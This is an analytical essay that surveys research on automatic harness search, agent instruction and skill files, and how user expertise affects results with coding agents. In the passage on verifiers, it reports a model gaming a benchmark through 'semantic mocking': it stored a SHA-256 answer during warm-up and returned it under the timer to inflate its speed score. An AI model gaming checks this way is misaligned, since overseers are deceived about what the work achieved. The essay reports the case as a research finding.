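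All four models in the study made sensible, familiar edits. Within two rounds, they had all shortened long command outputs, set time limits on commands and added compaction. Three also added a check that the agent had delivered its work before stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness then gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that the search had never used, but nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus. The original harness often crashed on that benchmark because a search printed too much text, and shortening the output raised the score from 34 to 90 percent. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

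This supports the second and third premises for basic engineering. Models found several standard practices from their own failures, and those practices worked elsewhere when the same failure occurred. But the result only matched harnesses that engineers had already built, and with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the average score fell by 9 points. Luna wrote a compaction step that deleted users' requests, which made its runs longer. It then treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and deleted even more.

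A single harness may also not suit every task. In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to adjust the harness before each task, using notes on what had worked and failed in an earlier Meta-Harness search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55.5 percent of 44 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks with the adjusted harness, 50.5 percent with the unadjusted one from Meta-Harness, and 52.3 percent with Terminus-KIRA, the best human-built harness they tested. The lead over Terminus-KIRA is between one and two tasks, averaged over five runs.

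The table compares held-out coding results from these studies, with scores in percent.

| Study | Model | Held-out tasks | Original harness | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average of three models | 34 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 450 from SWE-bench Verified | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| Xia and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.0 | 83.8 |
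| Xu | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.7 | 84.7 |
| Xu | GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Xu | GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0 | 34.0 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, 40-step limit | 150 from SWE-bench Verified | 31.6 | 59.3 |

The largest gain in success, on SWE-bench, would probably have been much smaller without a step limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 40 steps and counted unsubmitted work as a failure. Haiku 4.5 averaged 35.5 steps in the original harness, so it probably often ran out before submitting anything. The general Meta-Harness search cut the average to 18.8 steps and raised the score to 56.7 percent before any adjustment to individual tasks. Finishing sooner is still useful, since it also cut the cost per task by nearly two thirds.

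Of the two strong models tested on SWE-bench Verified with a harness found automatically on other benchmarks, one gained 1.8 points and the other did not improve. Searching for a better harness seems to help most when the original has an obvious fault that stops the model from finishing.

### Transfer to other work and other models

Automatically found harnesses tend to help less as new tasks become less similar to those used in the search. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a four-round search on three tasks that involve making software faster, each scored from 0 to 1. The new harness raised scores by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind. Its edits sound general, such as saving the best verified version and trying a bigger change when progress stalls, but they produced no clear gain on unrelated tasks such as training models.

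Harnesses also transfer partly between models. The harness Li and colleagues tuned for LongCat-2.0 added 0.03 with GPT-5.5. The one HarnessCompass found for GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2 to 73.6 percent, less than half the original gain. Xia and colleagues' harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised that model's Terminal-Bench score by 14.1 points and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's by 3.4. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), a harness tuned with a small Qwen model improved the average scores of five other models by 1.2 to 13.4 points, though on the same scientific discovery tasks. These results suggest that a harness can lose much of its benefit when the model changes, so it is often worthwhile to repeat the search for a new model, which software can do more easily than people.

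### Why the verifier matters most

A search can find reusable practices when the original harness has faults to fix, the search tasks resemble the later work, and something blocks edits that help only on those tasks. It also needs a reliable verifier, which matters most because without one nobody can tell good edits from bad ones. When Wang and colleagues withheld the tests from the search, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent on the tasks it was tuning for.

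*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that edits harnesses and can also rewrite its own instructions and tools between rounds. No later harness beat the first one on the validation tasks when the agent could only read old traces and scores. When it could run a draft harness on a task before submitting it, the chosen harness solved 41.1 percent of 108 held-out Python tasks, compared with 34.0 percent for the original.

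The researchers' logs show why reading about failures isn't enough. When the agent expected an edit to fix a failing task, the task passed in the next round only one time in ten. Across 18 searches, edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. These counts exclude the half of all observed changes in result that did not hold up when the researchers reran the task.

The full system solved 37.7 percent of 107 newer tasks in five programming languages, although its search had used only Python. The original harness solved 27.4 percent, and the best earlier method solved 29.3 percent. But each result comes from a single search, and the agents' checks on their drafts didn't always help. In one version, the agent's first nine checks all showed that its drafts had failed, and it soon stopped checking. Removing the checking tools from that version changed the held-out score by only 0.3 points. Agents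 that could revise their own procedures used the checks better, testing whether a draft broke a working task in 34 of 81 checks, compared with 2 of 89 for agents with fixed procedures.

Even an agent that checks everything can go wrong if it can fool the verifier. Li and colleagues had models write down lessons from one task and use them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". Its next task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. The model stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timer started. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster. Judged by score alone, the lesson had transferred to a new task. A team's own tests rarely get as much scrutiny as a popular benchmark's verifier.

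## What a general tool cannot know about a project

The advice to run the tests before finishing applies to almost any codebase, so one person can discover it and everyone else can copy it. But a rule that the billing service must never call the customer database directly is specific to one project and could be wrong for the next. The second premise is that people can discover most of the know-how behind good results once and then share it. Whether that's true depends on what people put in their user harnesses.

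An instruction to an agent can contain general practices, local knowledge, or aims. General practices work on nearly every project. Local knowledge, like the rule about the billing service, belongs to one project. Aims are also specific to a project, and they cover what the owner wants the product to do and which of several working results the owner would prefer. A new employee can learn most local facts by reading the code and running it, but has to ask somebody about the aims.

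### Ten instructions, sorted

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26 percent of them. Language models then split the files into 341,852 statements and labelled each one. Six of the ten instructions below are rules from that census in shortened form, and one is text that the web framework Next.js inserts automatically. Two come from Dawarich, a location-history app that Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*. The last comes from opshin, a compiler that Khatri (2026) used in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*

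| Instruction | Origin | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the work before declaring it done | Census | General practice |
| Don't write trivial tests | Census | General practice |
| Don't weaken a test to make it pass | Census | General practice |
| This framework may differ from what the model saw in training | Next.js | General practice |
| Check JavaScript formatting with Prettier | Dawarich's AGENTS.md | Local knowledge |
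| Check JavaScript formatting with Biome | Dawarich's CLAUDE.md | Local knowledge |
| "The full test suite takes >20 minutes" | opshin's AGENTS.md | Local knowledge |
| Write commit messages in the Conventional Commits format | Census | Local knowledge |
| Don't credit the AI in commit messages | Census | Aim |
| Don't nitpick style in code review | Census | Aim |

Anyone can copy the four general instructions, and the reminder to verify is already unnecessary with Claude Opus 5. The Next.js team writes a single warning that covers every project using the framework.

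Instructions that apply to only one project can still be easy to find. An agent can learn how long opshin's tests take by running them once, and it can usually infer the commit format from the project's history. Dawarich's two instruction files are harder to reconcile because they require different formatting programs. Shanto and colleagues found divergent guidance in 16 percent of the 386 pairs of matching sections they examined from projects with more than one instruction file. They point out that such a difference may be intentional. If it isn't, a maintainer may be the only one who knows which file is out of date.

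Knowing more about programming won't settle the last two instructions, because people who agree on every fact can still want different things. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4 percent forbid crediting the AI and 3.5 percent require it. Among those with rules on code review, 7.7 percent tell reviewers not to nitpick style and 7.0 percent ask them to check it.

### How much people already share

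General practices spread quickly, and programmers can get other people's for free. Zaninotto's audit for the French software company Marmelab covers 246 open-source repositories that describe themselves as harnesses or are popular projects containing one. Collections of ready-made material top his table, with 288,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) for superpowers and 260,000 for ECC. Claude Code's own public repository has 142,000. A collection called ponytail reached 141,000 in about three months. Stars measure interest in these collections, not the results of using them.

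Instruction files share much less text. Only 3.4 percent of the projects with such files have a paragraph that also appears word for word in the files of at least two other owners. Broad subjects recur, and about three quarters of projects have rules on code conventions, but Zarzycki found no specific subject that more than half of them cover. We can't work out from the census how much of the content is specific to one project, because two projects can state the same practice in different words. The subject labels are also rough, since the models' labels for broad areas matched Zarzycki's own reading at most half the time.

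### Guides and sensors

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler divides a user harness into guides and sensors. Guides, such as instruction files and skill files, come before the agent acts and make its first attempt more likely to be right. Sensors, such as tests, linters and reviews by a second model, check the result afterwards and give the agent something to correct. If a harness has only guides, nobody finds out whether the rules worked, while an agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes.

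In the phone-number example, the guide is a note in the skill file that the client library has to be regenerated after any schema change. A matching sensor would regenerate the library and fail if the result differed from the saved copy. Böckeler likes error messages that include instructions for the fix, since the agent will read them when it needs them.

Agents do not reliably follow a procedure that is only written down. *Skill 不够了，Agent 需要拼“生产系统”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an experiment called SIGIL in which researchers gave agents the same procedure in two forms. Agents completed 56 percent of the required steps when the procedure was ordinary text and 86 percent when software checked the conditions for each step.

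How hard it is to build good sensors depends on what they check. Internal code quality is the easiest to check, because existing programs reliably catch duplicated code, missing tests and broken boundaries between modules. Requirements such as speed take more work, because the team has to state them and write tests for them. Böckeler calls the remaining category, whether the software behaves as people need, "the elephant in the room". Most teams that give their agents a lot of freedom write a specification, let the agent write the tests, see that they pass, and then try the program by hand. She thinks this puts too much faith in the agent's tests.

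Suppose the developer asks for the program to accept customers without a phone number, and the agent fills the blank with 000-0000. It also writes a test that expects 000-0000, and the test passes because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Later, the company's texting service starts sending messages to that number. To catch the mistake, somebody has to compare the program's behaviour with what the developer meant, and no sensor can do that if the developer never made their intent clear.

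Some project-specific work may still become general. Böckeler writes that a few common types of service cover 80 percent of what most large companies need, so a company might package guides and sensors for each type. She also expects each team's copy to drift from the original, as copies of project templates do now.

### OpenAI's million lines

An OpenAI experiment shows what people do when agents write all the code. Over five months, a small team built a product of more than a million lines without typing any by hand. According to Huxiu, the product has real users and went through about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes), or roughly ten a day.

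Progress was slow at first because the agents' environment wasn't clear enough for them to work in, and the engineers spent much of their effort fixing it. They set up each working copy of the code to run its own instance of the application. They gave the agents access to the browser, screenshots, logs and performance figures so that agents could check the effects of their changes. They also replaced a huge AGENTS.md with a short index of documents elsewhere in the repository. Böckeler's *Harness Engineering* also lists custom linters and structural tests that enforce the architecture, and agents that periodically search for inconsistent documentation and broken rules.

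A toolmaker could supply a lot of this. Nearly every web project benefits when the agent can open a browser and read the logs. The custom linters are more specific to the project, because they enforce decisions about how this application is structured.

When Codex struggled, the engineers took this as a sign that a tool, a safeguard or a document was missing, and had Codex write it. Codex therefore wrote the user harness as well as the product, but people decided what the harness lacked. The team said its hardest problems were now "designing environments, feedback loops, and control systems."

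This is OpenAI's description of its own success, and Böckeler notes that the company has an interest in people believing it. She found nothing in it about how the team verified that the application does what it should, which she considers the hardest part. The team also had the advantage of starting from scratch. In an old codebase with an inconsistent structure, a harness is harder to build and the agent needs it more.

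### Whether the agent can write the harness itself

If Codex can write the linters and the documentation, perhaps it can also work out what is missing. An agent can read the whole repository, every past change, the review comments and the record of its own mistakes, and most local knowledge has left a trace there. If agents can collect that knowledge without help, it no longer matters that the second premise is false for it, because each project's agent can find what is specific to that project.

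Agents already help write instruction files. About a third of the files in the census show signs that they were created with reused text, a generator or AI help, and four in five sets of files were edited later. Researchers have tested how well this works by comparing agents given human-written guidance, model-written guidance or none.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. They ran four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, in three conditions: with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent generated with its tool's built-in command. They also tested model-written files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite.

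Model-written files lowered the success rate by 2 points on the new tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Compared directly, developers' files did about 4 points better than model-written ones (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence for human expertise, because the researchers made four such comparisons and each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

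The agents followed the files' instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helped push up costs by more than 20 percent with model-written files and by up to 19 percent with the developers' files. The codebase overviews in most files did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

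Khatri ran a similar test in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 17 tasks from three projects. Some agents got the developers' file, and others got a wiki to consult, which was machine-written for two of the projects. Neither detectably changed the success rate. The study is so small that it would miss a true 30-point effect almost half the time, so its examination of near misses is more useful. One task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent only retried after a failure, a poor design choice that no fact about the project would have fixed.

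The warning about opshin's slow tests seems to have changed how Claude worked. With the file, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though with only five tasks this could be luck. One run should have been enough for Claude to learn that the suite was slow, so an agent that can discover a local fact won't necessarily act on it.

Skill files written by people have much larger effects. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, using skill files from contributors who knew the work. With the skill files, average success rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent overall and from 37.6 to 49.2 percent on the 16 software engineering tasks. The researchers rejected candidate tasks where skill files made no measurable difference, so the gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

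In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skill files before it began the task. It then did worse than it did without skill files. Some of the files stated mistakes confidently, some were never opened, and writing them took effort away from the task. An earlier version of the benchmark showed an average loss of only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026). The larger loss doesn't mean that agents got worse at writing skill files, because the tasks changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts 79 tasks shared by the current set of 87 and an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 had also changed.

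The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with no guidance.

| Study | Agent | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Average of four agents | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| Khatri | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | +2.2 | +2.2 (wiki) |
| Khatri | Codex, GPT-5.5 | −2.0 | −5.9 (wiki) |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
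| Li, Liu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The large gains at the bottom of the table support the second premise. The skill files hold specialist procedures, such as how to analyse laboratory data, and each has to work for a class of problems. Contributors took them from public repositories or wrote them from experience. Experts wrote this knowledge down once, and all 18 combinations did better with it.

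The losses are weaker evidence against self-written harnesses than they seem, because the agents in SkillsBench wrote their files before attempting any task and so had no mistakes to learn from. The harness searches that worked on unseen tasks drew on many graded attempts. An agent with six months of recorded corrections in one repository is closer to those searches than to the SkillsBench agents, but none of these studies tested such an agent.

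Such an agent would still have to choose what to write down. When Shanto and colleagues had a model generate instruction files, only 19 percent of the sections they checked kept everything the developers had asked for. Another 61 percent kept the general purpose but lost particular requirements or conditions. They used GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, so current models would surely do better. But writing down everything doesn't solve the problem. In SkillsBench, compact skill files raised scores by 19 points and comprehensive ones by less than 1. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) tested all 31 combinations of five types of instruction with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, and including every type did not reliably improve the code. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents also lost much of the benefit of good skill files when they had to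 pick them out from many others.

Another danger is that an agent may trust an outdated instruction file over the code itself, as the title of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) indicates.

On this evidence, agents can't yet write skill files in advance that replace a good specialist's. The developers' own versions of ordinary instruction files hardly improved success, so there is little to replace. But these evaluations may not have measured what such files are for. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model turn each issue into a detailed description, and then graded the code only by whether it passed tests. If a file told the agent to reuse the project's existing date functions, doing so couldn't raise the score, because the grading didn't check for it.

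### Whether a maintainer would merge it

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code changes by whether a project's maintainers would merge them. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers build tasks from projects they run, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the code works, fits the existing design, follows the project's conventions and comes with tests that would catch real bugs.

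Much of this is left out of the request on purpose. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. An agent that fixes only the part described follows the request as written but leaves the product broken.

A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so an average of 45 percent doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45 percent of the changes. When Cognition released the benchmark on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8, Grok 4.7 with 28.6 and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the best result in its comparison.

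Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, and leads by 19 on the new one, which has larger changes and stricter criteria. Some models therefore seem much better than others at working out what a project expects, and later models may well be better still.

For now, even the best models often miss requirements they could have inferred from the request and the code. This suggests that agents need more than access to the repository. It doesn't show how much a written guide would help, because an agent can notice a criterion and still fail to meet it. Khatri's agents often failed for lack of engineering skill. A useful experiment would be to put the maintainers' criteria into an instruction file and run the benchmark again. If scores rose sharply, people who can put such standards into words would have a valuable skill.

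Writing the standards took a lot of work, even for experts who knew the projects well. In 80 percent of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and the reviews often revealed subtle cases the merged change had missed. In one project, an agent used for the audit found a security hole in the merged code. So agents can help improve a verifier, though here people still set the standard and reviewed the finding.

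Results on private code are similar. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' own codebases, such as getting billing right or moving customers to a new system. The best agent, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8 percent. Ten tasks is very few, but the agents can't have seen these solutions on the public internet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks outside ordinary programming from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

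### One request from two owners

Getting better at reading code won't help a tool find an aim that nobody has recorded. Suppose two companies use identical customer software, and each asks an agent to "clean up the old customer accounts." The first has promised its customers to delete data it no longer needs, so it wants accounts unused for two years deleted. The second repairs machines under ten-year warranties, so it needs every record and only wants the old accounts hidden from the sales team's screen. An agent that has only the code will do the same thing for both, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

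The agent can easily draft a verifier for either company. One would pass when the old accounts no longer exist, and the other when they are hidden but still retrievable. Both are sound. A stronger model can write them faster and with fewer errors, but choosing between them still requires knowing what the company wants.

The tool could ask whether to delete the accounts or hide them. The owner can answer in a few seconds without knowing anything about prompts. Asking good questions is a general practice, so toolmakers can train models to do it. That would replace much of the skill of writing a complete request in advance, and it is probably a bigger threat to prompt engineering than any search for better wording.

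Asking questions only helps so much, because an agent can ask only about choices it notices, and users already complain when Claude Code stops mid-job to ask. The owner also has to know the answer. For example, deleting an account might delete invoices that the company must keep for tax purposes. A good agent will point this out, but someone has to decide how to honor the privacy promise while keeping the invoices. A person who knows the business may see at once that the company can keep the invoices if it removes the names, while someone who doesn't may accept whichever option the agent lists first.

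Agents can ask fewer questions by learning from past choices, and automatic memory is a start. If the warranty company has twice hidden records instead of deleting them, hiding them is a sensible guess the third time. But past choices don't always show the reasons for them. A project whose history never credits an AI might forbid the credit, use a tool that doesn't add one, or not use AI at all. Past choices also help least with a new product, when the owner has made few of them and the early decisions matter most.

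An agent that asks questions and saves the answers can therefore remove most of the need for skill in phrasing requests, but someone still has to know what the answers should be. At the warranty company, the best person to direct the agent on this job may be the repair shop manager, who has never written an instruction file.

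## Whether skilled users still get better results

The repair shop manager knows which customer records to keep, but may not know that some database changes are irreversible, or when to use Claude Code's plan mode. These are different kinds of skill, and the fourth premise, that the remaining work needs no scarce human skill, could be true of only some of them.

Tool skill means knowing how a particular agent behaves, such as what belongs in its instruction file and when to start a new session. Engineering skill means knowing how to build software, for example that a deletion needs a backup or that a test can repeat the mistake in the code it checks. Subject knowledge means knowing the field the software serves, such as payroll or warranty law. This knowledge is broader than the local knowledge of one project, since an accountant can use most of it at the next employer.

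People who expect expertise to lose its value should predict different things about each kind than people who expect it to last.

| Kind of skill | If expertise loses its value | If expertise lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool skill | Beginners catch up as vendors build the tricks in | Every new model has new habits, so practised users stay ahead |
| Engineering skill | People who can't program get software that is just as good | Engineers stay ahead, above all on large or risky jobs |
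| Subject knowledge | The model supplies the knowledge or asks the right questions | Specialists pull further ahead, because each instruction sets off more work |

A gap in results between skilled and unskilled users isn't enough to show that the skill is scarce, because anyone might be able to learn it in an afternoon.

### What people add when the model improves

The clearest experiment on tool skill used image generators that are now three years old, so it is only indirect evidence about coding. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked how much of a better model's benefit depends on users changing their prompts. In December 2023 they gave each of 1,893 people one of 15 pictures to copy by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a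 bonus.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt. Participants did not know which version they had. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target, as computed by another neural network.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, scores rose by 0.0084, or 51 percent of the total gain. The rest came from the DALL-E 3 group's prompts, which were on average 24 percent longer and just as rich in nouns and adjectives. These prompts had no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra description helped only with DALL-E 3. The even split is rough, since the estimate for the prompts' share is only just statistically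 significant (p = 0.024).

GPT-4's rewriting removed 58 percent of the benefit of having DALL-E 3. It often added details or slightly changed what the person had meant, as one would expect, since it had the user's words but not the picture the user was trying to copy. The setup also put automation at a strong disadvantage, because a 2023 model made one rewrite, with no verifier and no second try. A coding agent that can run tests and correct itself is in a much better position, at least when the tests capture what the user wants.

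Half of the gain is weaker evidence for human prompting skill than it may sound, because Jahani and colleagues' participants weren't expert prompt engineers. They found the better prompts by trial and error in a session that typically lasted 22 minutes. Their contribution was necessary, but this evidence suggests that many people could make it.

The paper also has a small mathematical model of why skill should matter less as models improve. The quality of the output is

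Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs k. A user who chooses the most worthwhile amount of effort ends up with

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

With k = 0.05 and a model capability of 0.4, a novice with s = 0.25 reaches a quality of 0.50 and an expert with s = 1 reaches 0.875. If the model's capability doubles to 0.8, they reach 0.75 and about 0.94, so both do better and the gap between them halves.

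As predicted, DALL-E 3 helped weak performers more than strong ones in the experiment. However, both the experiment and the model behind the prediction involve a fixed task with a ceiling, which in the experiment is a perfect copy of a picture. Programmers with a better agent can take on bigger jobs, where the gap between weak and strong performers may open up again.

### Experienced users and newcomers

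If tool skill takes a long time to acquire, people who have used a tool for longer should get better results from it. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this with Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and used Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded.

The longer-term users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Their tasks also differed, so Anthropic compared conversations within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the choice of model, the type of use and the country, the gap rose to about 4 points.

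That rules out the simplest explanation, that early users pick easier categories of task, but they may still be different kinds of people from later users. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost a year for every year since the user signed up. A year of using Claude is unlikely to add a year of education, so much of that difference probably comes from who signed up early and what they use it for.

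Experienced users could also appear more successful because less successful users quit. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70 percent of their conversations, half succeed in 60 percent, and nobody improves. If the less successful half leave within six months, the remaining users succeed 70 percent of the time, while new users average 65 percent. Anthropic would then see a 5-point advantage for experience. Comparing people within the same task doesn't remove this problem. Following the same users over time would help, and Anthropic expects to be able to separate these explanations better as its data grow.

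Even if practice caused the entire difference of 3 to 5 points, that would be a modest gain for half a year or more of it. But most of these conversations weren't about programming, and skill with the tool can make less difference in ordinary chat than in a coding agent with its own instruction files and hooks.

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the results on Cursor's own site, reports that more experienced developers accepted more of the agent's edits. Each standard deviation of work experience was associated with an acceptance rate about 6 percent higher than average. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives the standard deviation as 6.6 years and the sample as 86,665 developers. If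 the average developer accepted half of all edits, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53 percent.

Schulz expected the opposite, and offers three explanations. Experienced developers may be better at setting rules and managing context, which is tool skill. They may be more confident in judging code, which is engineering skill if the confidence is justified. Or they may bring better-defined tasks, which are easier for an agent. The acceptance rate can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't measure code quality, because a careless developer accepts a lot of edits too.

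The experienced developers also asked more often for a plan before any code. Sarkar suggests, as LeadDev reports, that programming may be shifting from typing towards "instructing and evaluating agents." Toolmakers can help beginners plan first, as plan mode already does, but it is harder to help them recognise a bad plan.

Sarkar's best-known finding is that companies merged 39 percent more code changes after Cursor made the agent the default, relative to companies that didn't have Cursor. The comparison was between 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without, so it can't show whether the extra output came from skilled developers or from everyone.

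### Knowing the subject and knowing how to program

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to separating engineering skill from subject knowledge. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that task, on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

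A session counted as a "verified success", the strictest measure, only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. Novices reached this in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users in the middle of the scale or higher. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77 percent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the same higher groups. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated software workers from others, so differences in assignments don't fully explain the novices' poorer results.

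A programming background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. The gap for partial success was one percentage point. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software workers, though Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they're satisfied.

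Taken at face value, these results suggest lower pay for engineering skill and only moderately higher pay for subject knowledge. Nearly all the benefit of subject knowledge came from moving from novice to intermediate, and deep mastery added a little more. Most people already have at least an intermediate grasp of their own job.

But the method could produce part of the expertise gap. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and it counted passing tests as evidence of success. A user who asks for tests therefore tends to score higher on both expertise and success. The model also considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. If a session goes wrong because Claude misunderstands the project, even a knowledgeable user may look confused. A rating made before the session, for example from an exam or colleagues, would avoid this.

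The raw figures on how much Claude does per prompt also exaggerate the difference between experts and novices. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, 140 percent more than the five or so set off by a novice's. After allowing for the type and value of the work and several other differences, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale added 9 percent, so the four steps from novice to expert add about 41 percent.

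Selection also affects the comparison between occupations. A lawyer who installs a coding agent and builds a tool for checking contracts is unusual among lawyers, and may have programmed as a hobby for years. The lawyer's tool may also be much easier to build than an engineer's change to a payment system. Code that passes its tests can still have a security hole or a design that nobody can extend a year later, and an engineer's training should help most in avoiding these problems.

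Sessions that ran into trouble are more telling. When there was clear evidence of something going wrong, such as repeated errors, experts still reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Experts' troubled sessions were also worth about twice as much, so they were probably recovering from harder problems. Better models will make such recoveries less necessary, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code had already fallen from 33 to 19 percent over the seven months. But the estimated value of an average session rose by 27 percent in the same period, which suggests that users took on more ambitious work as the tools improved.

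The gap between software workers and others stayed at five points over those seven months, while both groups' success rates rose. Although the period was short, this casts doubt on the idea that each better model automatically brings amateurs closer to professionals.

Subject knowledge may help partly because models match the level of their answers to the person asking. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. A beginner's vague question may therefore get a beginner-level answer, even when the model could give a better one. If so, model makers could remove this part of specialists' advantage through training.

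### Trials with experienced developers

The usage studies could not control who used the tool or what they used it for, but METR's trials controlled when people used it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

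Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. They had long experience of the code but were wrong about whether the tool was helping them, which is a reason to distrust anyone's account of their own skill with agents.

The trial gave little evidence that these developers were slow because they hadn't learned the tool. Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that one developer with more than 50 hours of earlier experience worked 38 percent faster with AI. A trial of 16 developers is too small to show whether the tool takes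 more than 50 hours to learn to use well or this developer was unusual for other reasons.

The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best. Developers also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, which fits the idea that local knowledge is hard to pass on. The trial compared each developer's speed with and without AI, so it doesn't show that expertise has become useless or harmful. Suppose a maintainer needs 60 minutes for a fix alone and 71 with AI, while a newcomer needs five hours alone and two and a half with AI. The newcomer gains far more from the tool, but the maintainer still finishes in less than half the newcomer's time. AI can therefore help beginners most, as some studies find, while experts using AI still get the best results.

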